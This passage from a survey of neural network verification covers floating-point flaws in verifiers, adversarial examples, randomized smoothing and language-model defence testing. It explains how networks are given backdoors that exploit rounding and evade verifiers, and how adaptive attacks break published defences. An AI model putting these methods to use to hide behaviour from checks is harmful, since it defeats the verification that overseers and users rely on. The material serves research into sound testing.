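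Bak and Tran worked backwards from every possible collision, meaning any situation with the two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision, and repeated the step from those positions. If the search always runs out of earlier positions, the rounded system is safe. If it reaches a point where the aircraft are too far apart for the system to be active, the system can steer an aircraft from there into a collision.

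Some trails did lead back that far. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found collisions that the original networks, without any rounding, also failed to prevent. When they limited the aircraft's own speed more tightly, they could prove the rounded system safe. So networks that had passed most of their formal checks in 2017 could still let two aircraft collide in ideal conditions. The 2017 proofs were correct, but calling the system "verified" would have hidden what they left out, as the word "proved" did for VIPER.

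Unlike "no collision", the claim researchers care about for a network that processes camera images has no precise definition, so they have to prove something else instead. They usually choose local robustness, which means that if the network labels a given photograph correctly, it also does so after any sufficiently small change. One VNN-COMP benchmark on indoor robots covers camera movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 questions, but the camera on a moving robot moves further than the benchmark covers.

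Another approach uses a second network as part of the specification. In a benchmark from Stony Brook, one network generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance over a small range of distances and scenes. This is closer to what a driver would want to know, but the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, so it does not cover fog if that network cannot generate fog.

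In *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that few had been validated in the real world. They also listed scaling to large models and integrating verification with training as unsolved problems. Faster verifiers would help with scale but would not supply the missing specifications.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show that proving a property can fall well short of proving a safety claim. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A language model first turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. To build the specification, the benchmark's makers reworded a question in several ways and drew the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the small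 network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover new wordings that fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may be a list of numbers that no real sentence would produce.

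## Errors found in neural network verifiers since 2020

Neural network verifiers are large programs and, like proof assistants, can have bugs. Even when correctly programmed, most verifiers have a weakness because they treat a network as if it calculated with real numbers, while a deployed network calculates with rounded ones.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Networks normally run in floating point, a number format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so

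(1,000 + 4) − 1,000 = 0, but (1,000 − 1,000) + 4 = 4.

The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, so rounding errors are normally tiny. But a neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the rounded result can change with the order of the additions. That order depends on the processor, the software library and even how many images the network handles at once, and it may vary between runs on processors that add in parallel. The deployed network may therefore compute any of several functions that differ slightly from the one the proof describes.

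### Images at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error could invalidate proofs about ordinary networks. They trained two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour pictures, to resist slight changes to an image. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns each question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver.

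In "Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error", Kai Jia and Martin Rinard started with an image for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved that no small change would alter the label. They dimmed the image until the proof only just succeeded and would have failed if they had reduced the brightness by roughly another ten-millionth. They then used the verifier to find an image within the permitted changes that the network barely classified correctly. They altered this image's pixels at random, by up to two ten-millionths of the brightness range, until rounding errors made the network misclassify it.

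Jia and Rinard tried to use rounding errors to make networks misclassify slightly altered images that a verifier had certified they would classify correctly. They tested 64 images with five ways of running the networks, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast method of computing convolutions, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. They made the images for the attack but used networks that had not been built for it. An image file with the usual 256 brightness levels could not record changes as small as those the attack used, because one level is about 20,000 times bigger. A program that rescales images before classifying them could still produce such values.

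Jia and Rinard had less success misleading CROWN, an incomplete verifier that only computes bounds. CROWN could prove robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, so its loose bounds worked as a safety margin. To mislead it, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network whose answer depended on a difference of one ten-millionth.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

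In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built neural networks containing a backdoor, a part of the network that can change its behaviour completely. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), the attack exploited rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation solver so that the solver would miss the backdoor. When Szász and colleagues tried such a network on eight verifiers, three missed the backdoor, four caught it and one stopped with a solver error.

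"No Soundness in the Real World" (2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds cover what the network would output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they cover whatever the network may output on the machine that runs it. The paper's attack uses networks built to behave differently on different machines, and it works even if the verifier makes no rounding errors.

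Szász and colleagues used a single neuron that adds fixed numbers as a switch. One version adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. Computed from left to right, the result is 512. But if the computer starts with 2⁵³, the 64-bit format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds each sum back to 2⁵³ and the final result is 0. They connected the neuron to a digit classifier so that an unexpected result changed the classifier's answers. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11 percent with the switch off and 0.11 percent with it on.

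The study used four kinds of switch, one that responds to the precision of the numbers and three that respond to the order in which they are added. The order switches were tested in eight environments, which differed in software library, processor and number of images per batch. The eight verifiers were run in ten configurations.

| Switch | Environments that set it off | Verifier configurations that missed it |
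|---|---|---|
| Precision (32-bit or 64-bit) | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest (the 512 ones) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easiest order switch, the same network on the same graphics processor scored 0.11 percent when it classified images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it classified them ten at a time. The order switch that fooled every verifier never activated in any environment. The precision switch is more worrying because it also fooled every verifier and an engineer could activate it just by choosing a different number format.

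Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help. The 512 ones would always add up to 512, so a proof that the network behaves well would be correct for the mathematical network but not necessarily for the deployed one. Fetzer made much the same point in 1988 about programs and the machines that run them. A verifier can cover the deployed network if it follows the exact order of operations and rounding rules, but this does not work when the order changes from run to run. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst possible order is NP-hard, and they did not propose a practically sound verifier.

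### Verifying the program instead

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. A C program fixes the number format and, for the most part, the order of operations, and general software verifiers are supposed to handle both. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

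One task concerns the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, it always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 when x is three millionths larger. A verifier that assumes real numbers would therefore prove that the program's output always increases with x, when it does not.

With 15 minutes per task, the tools were right 11 percent of the time, wrong 3 percent of the time, and otherwise reached no conclusion. Of their 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22 percent) were wrong. Most of these errors were false alarms, but in ten cases, all from PeSCo, the tool made the dangerous error of declaring an unsafe program safe. Only one of the eight tools solved any of the tasks taken from VNN-COMP.

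All five researchers help develop ESBMC, one of the tools they tested, which solved 162 tasks without an error. The first version of the benchmark had exposed a fault in how ESBMC carried out proofs by induction. On the newer benchmark, ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts before the fix and none after it. A later version of ESBMC solved more tasks but got ten wrong.

### Planted counterexamples

If a network verifier reports that a property holds and nobody can find a counterexample, the property may be true or the counterexample may just be hard to find. This was less of a problem for testers of C compilers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by planting counterexamples. It trains 26 networks to go wrong on 206 chosen inputs and to behave well almost everywhere else, so that the usual attacks would not find the planted inputs. Any verifier that claims to prove a property with a planted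 counterexample must be wrong.

The benchmark exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Huan Zhang, who helped make the benchmark, also leads the team behind alpha-beta-CROWN, the strongest verifier. A verifier that passes the benchmark may still have a bug that none of the 26 networks triggers.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but users normally have to trust a verifier when it reports that a property holds. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) concerns verifiers that also produce a proof for a separate, simpler program to check.

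The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, shows what such a proof contains. The proof that y never exceeds 1.5 starts by assuming that it does, then splits into cases by the sign of x.

- If x is at least 0, then y = x, so y − x must be 0. But y is more than 1.5 and x is at most 1, so y − x is more than 0.5.
- If x is at most 0, then y = −x, so y + x must be 0. But y is more than 1.5 and x is at least −1, so y + x is more than 0.5.

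The proof records the split and, for each case, the multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and checks the arithmetic, which it can do in exact fractions. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or whether it made rounding errors.

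For real networks, these proofs are extremely large, partly because the verifier saves every intermediate bound in case it is needed later. Isac and colleagues trace each contradiction back to the bounds it depends on and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. Shrinking the proofs added 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time, on top of the time needed to produce them.

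Their method suits verifiers that solve linear programs and split cases, but the fastest tools mostly propagate bounds on graphics processors. Even a checked proof applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, so it protects against a faulty verifier but not against the switches that Szász and colleagues built.

### Wrong answers in the competition

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool that guesses gains on average only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. In 2026 the penalty kept alpha-beta-CROWN from first place on a version of SoundnessBench that its own team had submitted. It got 59 of the 60 questions right and one wrong, for 440 points, while Vibecheck got 53 right and none wrong, for 530.

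The penalty for wrong answers is limited because a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270 points. The organisers counted this as zero, so more wrong answers there would not have lowered its score.

When tools disagree, the competition organisers accept a reported violation if its counterexample is valid, and otherwise accept the reported proof. In 2025 they found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the main track twice. The tools had 62 incorrect results when a counterexample had to violate the property on the organisers' machine with no tolerance, and 495 when it could fall short of a violation by up to a millionth.

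The second count is misleading. Suppose an output must stay below 5, and a supposed counterexample gives 4.9999995. Accepting it enforces a stricter property than the original, and a tool that correctly proved the original then loses 150 points. Most of the errors in both counts came from SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of computing guaranteed bounds. Its author calls its reports that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound".

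The 2026 rules handle this better by requiring the input to satisfy the specification exactly and having the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but the other tools keep theirs too, so two contradictory answers can both earn full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the fixed environment also rounds its numbers.

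The 2026 report lists 1,135 incorrect results in the main track, but 955 of these came from Agate, an early prototype. Its author traced many of them to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. The other 12 tools had 180 incorrect results and 24,126 correct ones, an error rate of 0.7 percent. The top three, alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, together had one incorrect result in almost 9,000 answers.

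These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. They also omit some errors, because no tool loses points when every tool wrongly reports that a property holds. Both years' reports list requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Who built the network

Verifier builders can fairly reply that rounding rarely changes an answer unless someone deliberately constructs a case where it does. Manino and colleagues found some evidence for this when they translated VNN-COMP networks into C and rechecked the counterexamples that other verifiers had found. The violation failed to reappear in only 2 of 208 unsafe tasks, which they dropped. Most builders also claim to prove results only about the mathematical network, but PyRAT's team claims that its results also cover floating-point errors when PyRAT runs on an ordinary processor.

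For engineers who verify a network they trained themselves, this reply is mostly convincing. They can require a margin, for example that the correct label's score beats the others by a clear amount. In Jia and Rinard's attack on ordinary networks, the largest difference in scores that random changes overcame was 0.00032. A margin well above that would probably prevent accidental failures, although Jia and Rinard stress that it guarantees nothing. Rounding errors are also unlikely to be the weakest part of the argument. An error in the seventh digit is much less serious than the problem Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu networks, which could let aircraft collide because the verified properties did not rule it out.

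A margin on the output does not protect against rounding errors when the network comes from a dishonest supplier. A company might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's network, and the supplier can magnify a rounding error until it controls the answer. The company could insist on a quantised network, which restricts its values to fixed steps so that the computer can calculate with whole numbers. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, provided the total fits in the available space, so a switch that depends on the order of addition would not work.

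## Tested and certified robustness to adversarial inputs since 2013

An attacker can control a network's answers without having built it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every network and every image they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

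Random changes to an input cause far fewer errors than changes chosen to mislead a network. One network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them almost unreadable, but it got every digit wrong after much smaller changes chosen to mislead it. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks that had not been used to find them. Digits altered to mislead a simple linear classifier fooled a small neural network 48 percent of the time, while random noise twice as strong fooled it 5 percent of the time.

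Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. A simple calculation shows how linearity could be enough. Suppose a classifier takes the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 0.02, so a tester who tried a million of them would conclude that the classifier was very stable.

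Goodfellow and colleagues also used adversarial examples as training data, which became known as adversarial training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later developed a stronger version. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training images small. Madry's version looks for weights that make the average of

max error(image + change), over all permitted changes,

small. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the developers run an attack on each image during training and use the worst result it finds.

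"Permitted" means allowed by the threat model, which defines what the attacker knows and can do. Most image researchers assume the attacker knows everything about the network but limit how much the attacker can change the image. Some limit the change to each pixel value separately, for example to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Others limit the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

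### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient to work out how to alter each pixel to increase the network's error. Many published defences seemed to work because they made the gradient useless for this. Adversarial examples still existed, but gradient-based attacks could no longer find them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, under the threat model set out in each paper.

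Some of the defences processed every image before passing it to the network, for example by rounding its brightness values. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and does not show an attacker how to change the image. But this processing changes the image very little, so Athalye and colleagues ran the defence as designed and computed the gradient as if the processing step did nothing. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

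One of the random defences resized each image by an unpredictable amount and padded its edges. Its designers had called an attack over all possible random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

The two unbroken defences both used adversarial training. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, the network that Madry and colleagues had trained classified 47 percent of small photographs correctly. One of the broken defences had added another method to adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy. Its accuracy under the new attack was 30 percent, so the added method had made the network less robust than adversarial training alone.

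Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms that should have made the designers suspicious. Knowing the network's weights should never make an attack less successful, because the attacker can ignore them. If it does, the attacker's search has probably got stuck. An attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based search misses, something is wrong with the gradient.

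After this, researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. The share of papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got round them all. For most, accuracy fell to that of a baseline network with no such defence.

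Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, before they knew which ones would fail. They needed no new attack techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. One defence, published two years after Athalye's paper, deliberately masked the gradient.

Reviewers at the field's most selective conferences accepted at least 20 defences that other researchers then broke, mostly within a year or two. Designers have little incentive to find an attack that breaks their own defence, and reviewers seldom have time to look for one.

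### Adaptive testing as the norm

Researchers responded by setting stricter standards of evidence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) included a checklist. As summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it recommends that researchers attack their own defence adaptively, use several kinds of attack, and confirm that each attack has run long enough to reach its full effect.

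In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein turned part of this advice into AutoAttack, a program that runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth searches at random without using the gradient, so masking the gradient does not stop it. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers.

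A standard program such as AutoAttack makes results comparable, and designers cannot weaken it to make their own defence look stronger. But Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A new defence may fail in a way that AutoAttack's designers did not anticipate. A good AutoAttack score is therefore a minimum requirement. To be believed, a designer also has to publish a serious attempt to break the defence.

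A network's accuracy under the attacks tested is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, because a better attack can lower it. A lower limit requires a proof that no attack within the threat model works.

### Training for certificates

Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case error because it relies on the worst change an attack finds, whereas certified training overestimates it. In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, and separately Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, replaced the network during training with a looser mathematical description that covers everything the network could output for any permitted change. This description is convex (roughly, it has no hollows or separate pieces), so standard methods can quickly bound the worst error it allows, and training then reduces that bound. An image is certified if the bound shows that the correct label still scores highest under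 every permitted change.

Other researchers trained networks using interval bounds, the simple ranges from the x − x example. These are looser than convex bounds for an ordinary network, but they take much less computation, and training can push the network towards weights for which they are tight.

The difficulty is that networks with tight bounds tend to be simple. Wong and colleagues reported that their method typically regularised networks so strongly that many weights became exactly zero. In early 2019 none of these methods worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

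### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided the problem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by building a second classifier from any existing one, without analysing the network. The second classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every brightness value in each copy, has the original classifier label the copies, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation s.

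Earlier researchers had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it. Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least pA on a noisy copy, and every other label has a probability of at most pB. Then no change shorter than

R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB))

can alter the second classifier's answer. F is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so F(p) is the number of standard deviations from the centre below which a fraction p of the curve lies. F(0.5) is 0, and F(0.977) is about 2.

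The proof depends on how much the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the attacked image. When an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. If d is small compared with s, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes cannot change.

The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move. Along the direction of the move, the copies form a bell curve whose centre is s × F(pA) from the boundary. Moving the centre a distance d towards the boundary reduces this gap by d, which is d/s in units of s. Cohen and colleagues proved that no classifier with the same pA can lose votes faster. So F(pA) falls by at most d/s, and by the same argument F(pB) rises by at most d/s. The runner-up cannot overtake the winner until 2d/s equals F(pA) − F(pB), and solving for d gives R.

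The argument holds for any original classifier, including one with billions of weights or one that is not a neural network. It resembles the safety filters of control theory in this respect.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the certifier has to estimate it by sampling. Suppose s is 0.5 and all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. This is failure-free testing again, with a differing label as the failure. At 99.9 percent confidence, the probability of a differing label is below ln(1,000)/100,000, or about 7 in 100,000. So pA is at least 0.99993 and pB is at most 0.00007. F gives 3.81 and −3.81, and the radius is

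R = 0.25 × (3.81 + 3.81) ≈ 1.9.

A change of length 1.9 could alter a thousand of a photograph's 150,000 values by about 15 brightness levels each, or all of them by about one level. The radius would be about 0.8 if 95,000 of the 100,000 copies agreed, and would grow only to about 2.2 if a million copies were used and all agreed.

The guarantee is partly statistical, since each certificate has up to a 0.1 percent chance of giving too large a radius. But it is much stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary tests, because the theorem covers every change within the radius, including those nobody has thought of, and sampling is used only to estimate pA. The certifier also draws the noise itself, so the trials are independent and representative, which is seldom true of tests on aircraft or cars. As with other verifiers, rounding errors need separate treatment.

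In use, the smoothed classifier's answer can only be estimated, by taking a vote over noisy copies of the picture. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, which is too long for most applications. Labelling a picture from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the method gave no answer for 12 percent of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1 percent. An attacker who cannot change the answer may still be able to prevent the classifier from giving one, which for a self-driving car could be nearly as bad as a wrong answer.

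The table gives the results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius. A picture counts as certified only if the predicted label is also correct.

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Noise level s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

The figures come from 500 test images, so they could easily be off by four percentage points. Adding more noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. Even so, this was the first approach to give a useful guarantee at this scale with networks of normal size.

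### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Later work on smoothing mostly improves the classifier that labels the noisy copies. Diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, are already trained to remove noise, so one can be placed in front of an ordinary classifier to clean each copy. The theorem still applies because it covers any classifier, including this combination. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify 71 percent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, up from 49 percent in 2019. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) splits the denoising into several guided steps. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors.

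The main alternative is the Lipschitz network, whose design limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. If moving the input by a distance d can never move a two-way classifier's score by more than d, a score of 0.3 cannot change sign unless the input moves by at least 0.3. This guarantee is deterministic and requires no sampling.

Designers have struggled to get a useful limit on how much a deep network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If each of ten layers might double that distance, the limit for the whole network is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, even if no real pair of images ever moves that far apart. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build their network largely from operations that rotate or shift data without stretching it, so the limit is 1 however many layers they add. They scaled the design to two billion parameters.

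*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading methods for input changes of limited length. The two methods are closely related. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, points out that adding noise limits how fast F(pA) can change, and derives Cohen's radius from that limit.

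*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analyses 186 models from RobustBench, gives the best tested accuracies. The table lists them beside the certified accuracies of Hu and colleagues. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small photographs in ten classes.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Evidence | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | tested | 93.6% | 75.3% |
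| CIFAR-10 | length 0.5 | tested | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 0.42 | certified | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 0.14 | certified | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels per value | tested | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | length 0.14 | certified | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | length 1 | certified | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The second and third rows are the closest to a fair comparison. The tested accuracy is more than 30 points higher, even though the test allows slightly larger changes. Part of the gap exists because networks built for certification are weaker, and part because certificates understate robustness. Undiscovered attacks could also account for some of it. On ImageNet, the per-value limit allows the attacker much larger changes than the table suggests, since changing every value of a 224 by 224 picture by 4 levels produces a change of length about 6.

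Methods that prove robustness without sampling still have lower certified accuracy than randomized smoothing. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues certified 22.4 percent of images, well below the 37 percent that smoothing reached in 2019 but a large improvement on the 14.2 percent of an earlier Lipschitz network.

Tested robustness has improved slowly. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images whose values may each be altered by up to 8 levels rose from 47 percent in 2018 to 75 percent, almost entirely through adversarial training with more data and larger networks. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, though *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a projection that accuracy will level off near 90 percent, partly because some of the altered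 images also fool people. The test's specification is flawed for such images, because the label it counts as correct is no longer clearly right.

### Whether small changes are the real threat

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most of this work had little to do with security. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no convincing example. One of the five critics, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written the papers of 2013 and 2014.

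Researchers often justified work on adversarial inputs by describing an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make driverless cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car has to cope with a missing sign however well its classifier works. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to evade detection, because viewers tolerate it. Spammers make their images from scratch, so there is no original for the altered image to resemble.

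The usual limits on pixel changes are also poor measures of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but changes many pixel values. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Amin Ghiasi and colleagues that uses this weakness against certified classifiers. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but it lies outside the region that the original's certificate covers and receives its own certificate for the wrong label.

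No theorem is violated here, because a certificate only gives a distance within which the label does not change, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues explain in *Position* (2025). It does not show that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the input. For example, a classifier that gave every picture the same label would receive a certificate for every picture.

A certificate can still be useful to someone who knows the attacker's limits. If an attacker can change a picture by a distance of at most 0.3, and the picture that arrives has a certified radius of 0.5, then the classifier would have given the original picture the same label. But the limit of 0.3 has to be justified outside the mathematics, and for most systems nobody can do that. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "certified" will persuade buyers to skip other precautions, the same problem that arose with VIPER.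 They also warn that attackers can use certificates to narrow their search, and recommend that only trusted people see them.

Defenders of the research give other reasons for it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that the failures show a large difference between how people and machines make decisions, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails against small changes fails against that attacker too.

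Gilmer and colleagues were right that someone protecting a real system should start from what its attackers actually do. A proof about changes of length 0.5 gives very little evidence about whether a car will stop at a junction. But the great advantage of the narrow threat model was that it made claims precise enough to disprove. Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues could refute 20 defences because each was published with a specific claim about what it would withstand.

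### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel found that the 186 models were on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers for the same pictures, depending on the kind of picture and the permitted change. Robustness explains only part of this gap, because the best ordinary classifiers often use better designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could match all 30 designs directly, the average gap was 8.5 points.

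Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. The most robust ImageNet model classifies 78.8 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and 62.1 percent under attack. The best ordinary classifier gets 91 percent of unaltered pictures right. Even if it gets every attacked picture wrong, it makes fewer mistakes overall than the robust model unless attackers alter more than about one picture in six. Few systems face that many attacks. But this comparison counts all mistakes equally, and attackers choose the ones that do the most harm.

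Some theorists have argued that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable, and others that better training or a better definition of robustness would remove it. The evidence supports neither view fully. The average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unaltered pictures rose from 63 percent in 2019 to 77 percent in 2024, which means that much of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable. But no robust model in Bunzel's comparison matched the best ordinary model, and only two beat an ordinary network of matching design, each by less than half a percentage point.

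### Defences of language models

Some of the researchers who called for adaptive testing of earlier defences now call for it in language models. Rando and colleagues (2025), who include Carlini and Florian Tramèr, both of whom had studied the earlier broken defences, hold language model defences to the same standard. They report that the original tests of some of these defences overestimated how well they worked.

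Rando and colleagues argue that the standard for testing defences is much harder to meet for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier's wrong labels are easy to count, but harmful output from a language model has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge it. The judging model makes mistakes, and a defence built like it can score well without being effective. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes tests difficult to repeat. Rando and colleagues found that people were still discovering failures that automated searches missed, so no equivalent of AutoAttack could serve even as a reliable minimum test.

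A more basic obstacle to certifying language models is that there is no natural limit on the inputs a proof would have to cover. An image classifier's certificate covers every image within some distance of the original. A language model has no comparable boundary, because users can type anything and a harmful answer is harmful whatever the question was.

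## Driverless cars since 2016

Nobody can list everything a driverless car might meet on a public road, just as nobody can list everything a user might type to a chatbot. But a crash is much easier to recognise than a harmful answer, and the police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, so driverless cars can be compared with a measured human record. Hardly any other AI system can. The dispute has been about how anyone could know that a car is safer than human drivers, preferably before it carries passengers.

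### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the arithmetic of failure-free testing to road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars, later Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in the previous six years.

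Showing that the car is better than people usually takes far longer. Let H be the human death rate per mile and L the car's true rate. In n miles the car causes about Ln deaths, but chance moves that number up or down by roughly √(Ln). For 95 percent confidence that the car is better, the expected saving of (H − L)n deaths has to be at least 1.645 times as large as this chance variation, which gives

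n ≥ L × (1.645/(H − L))².

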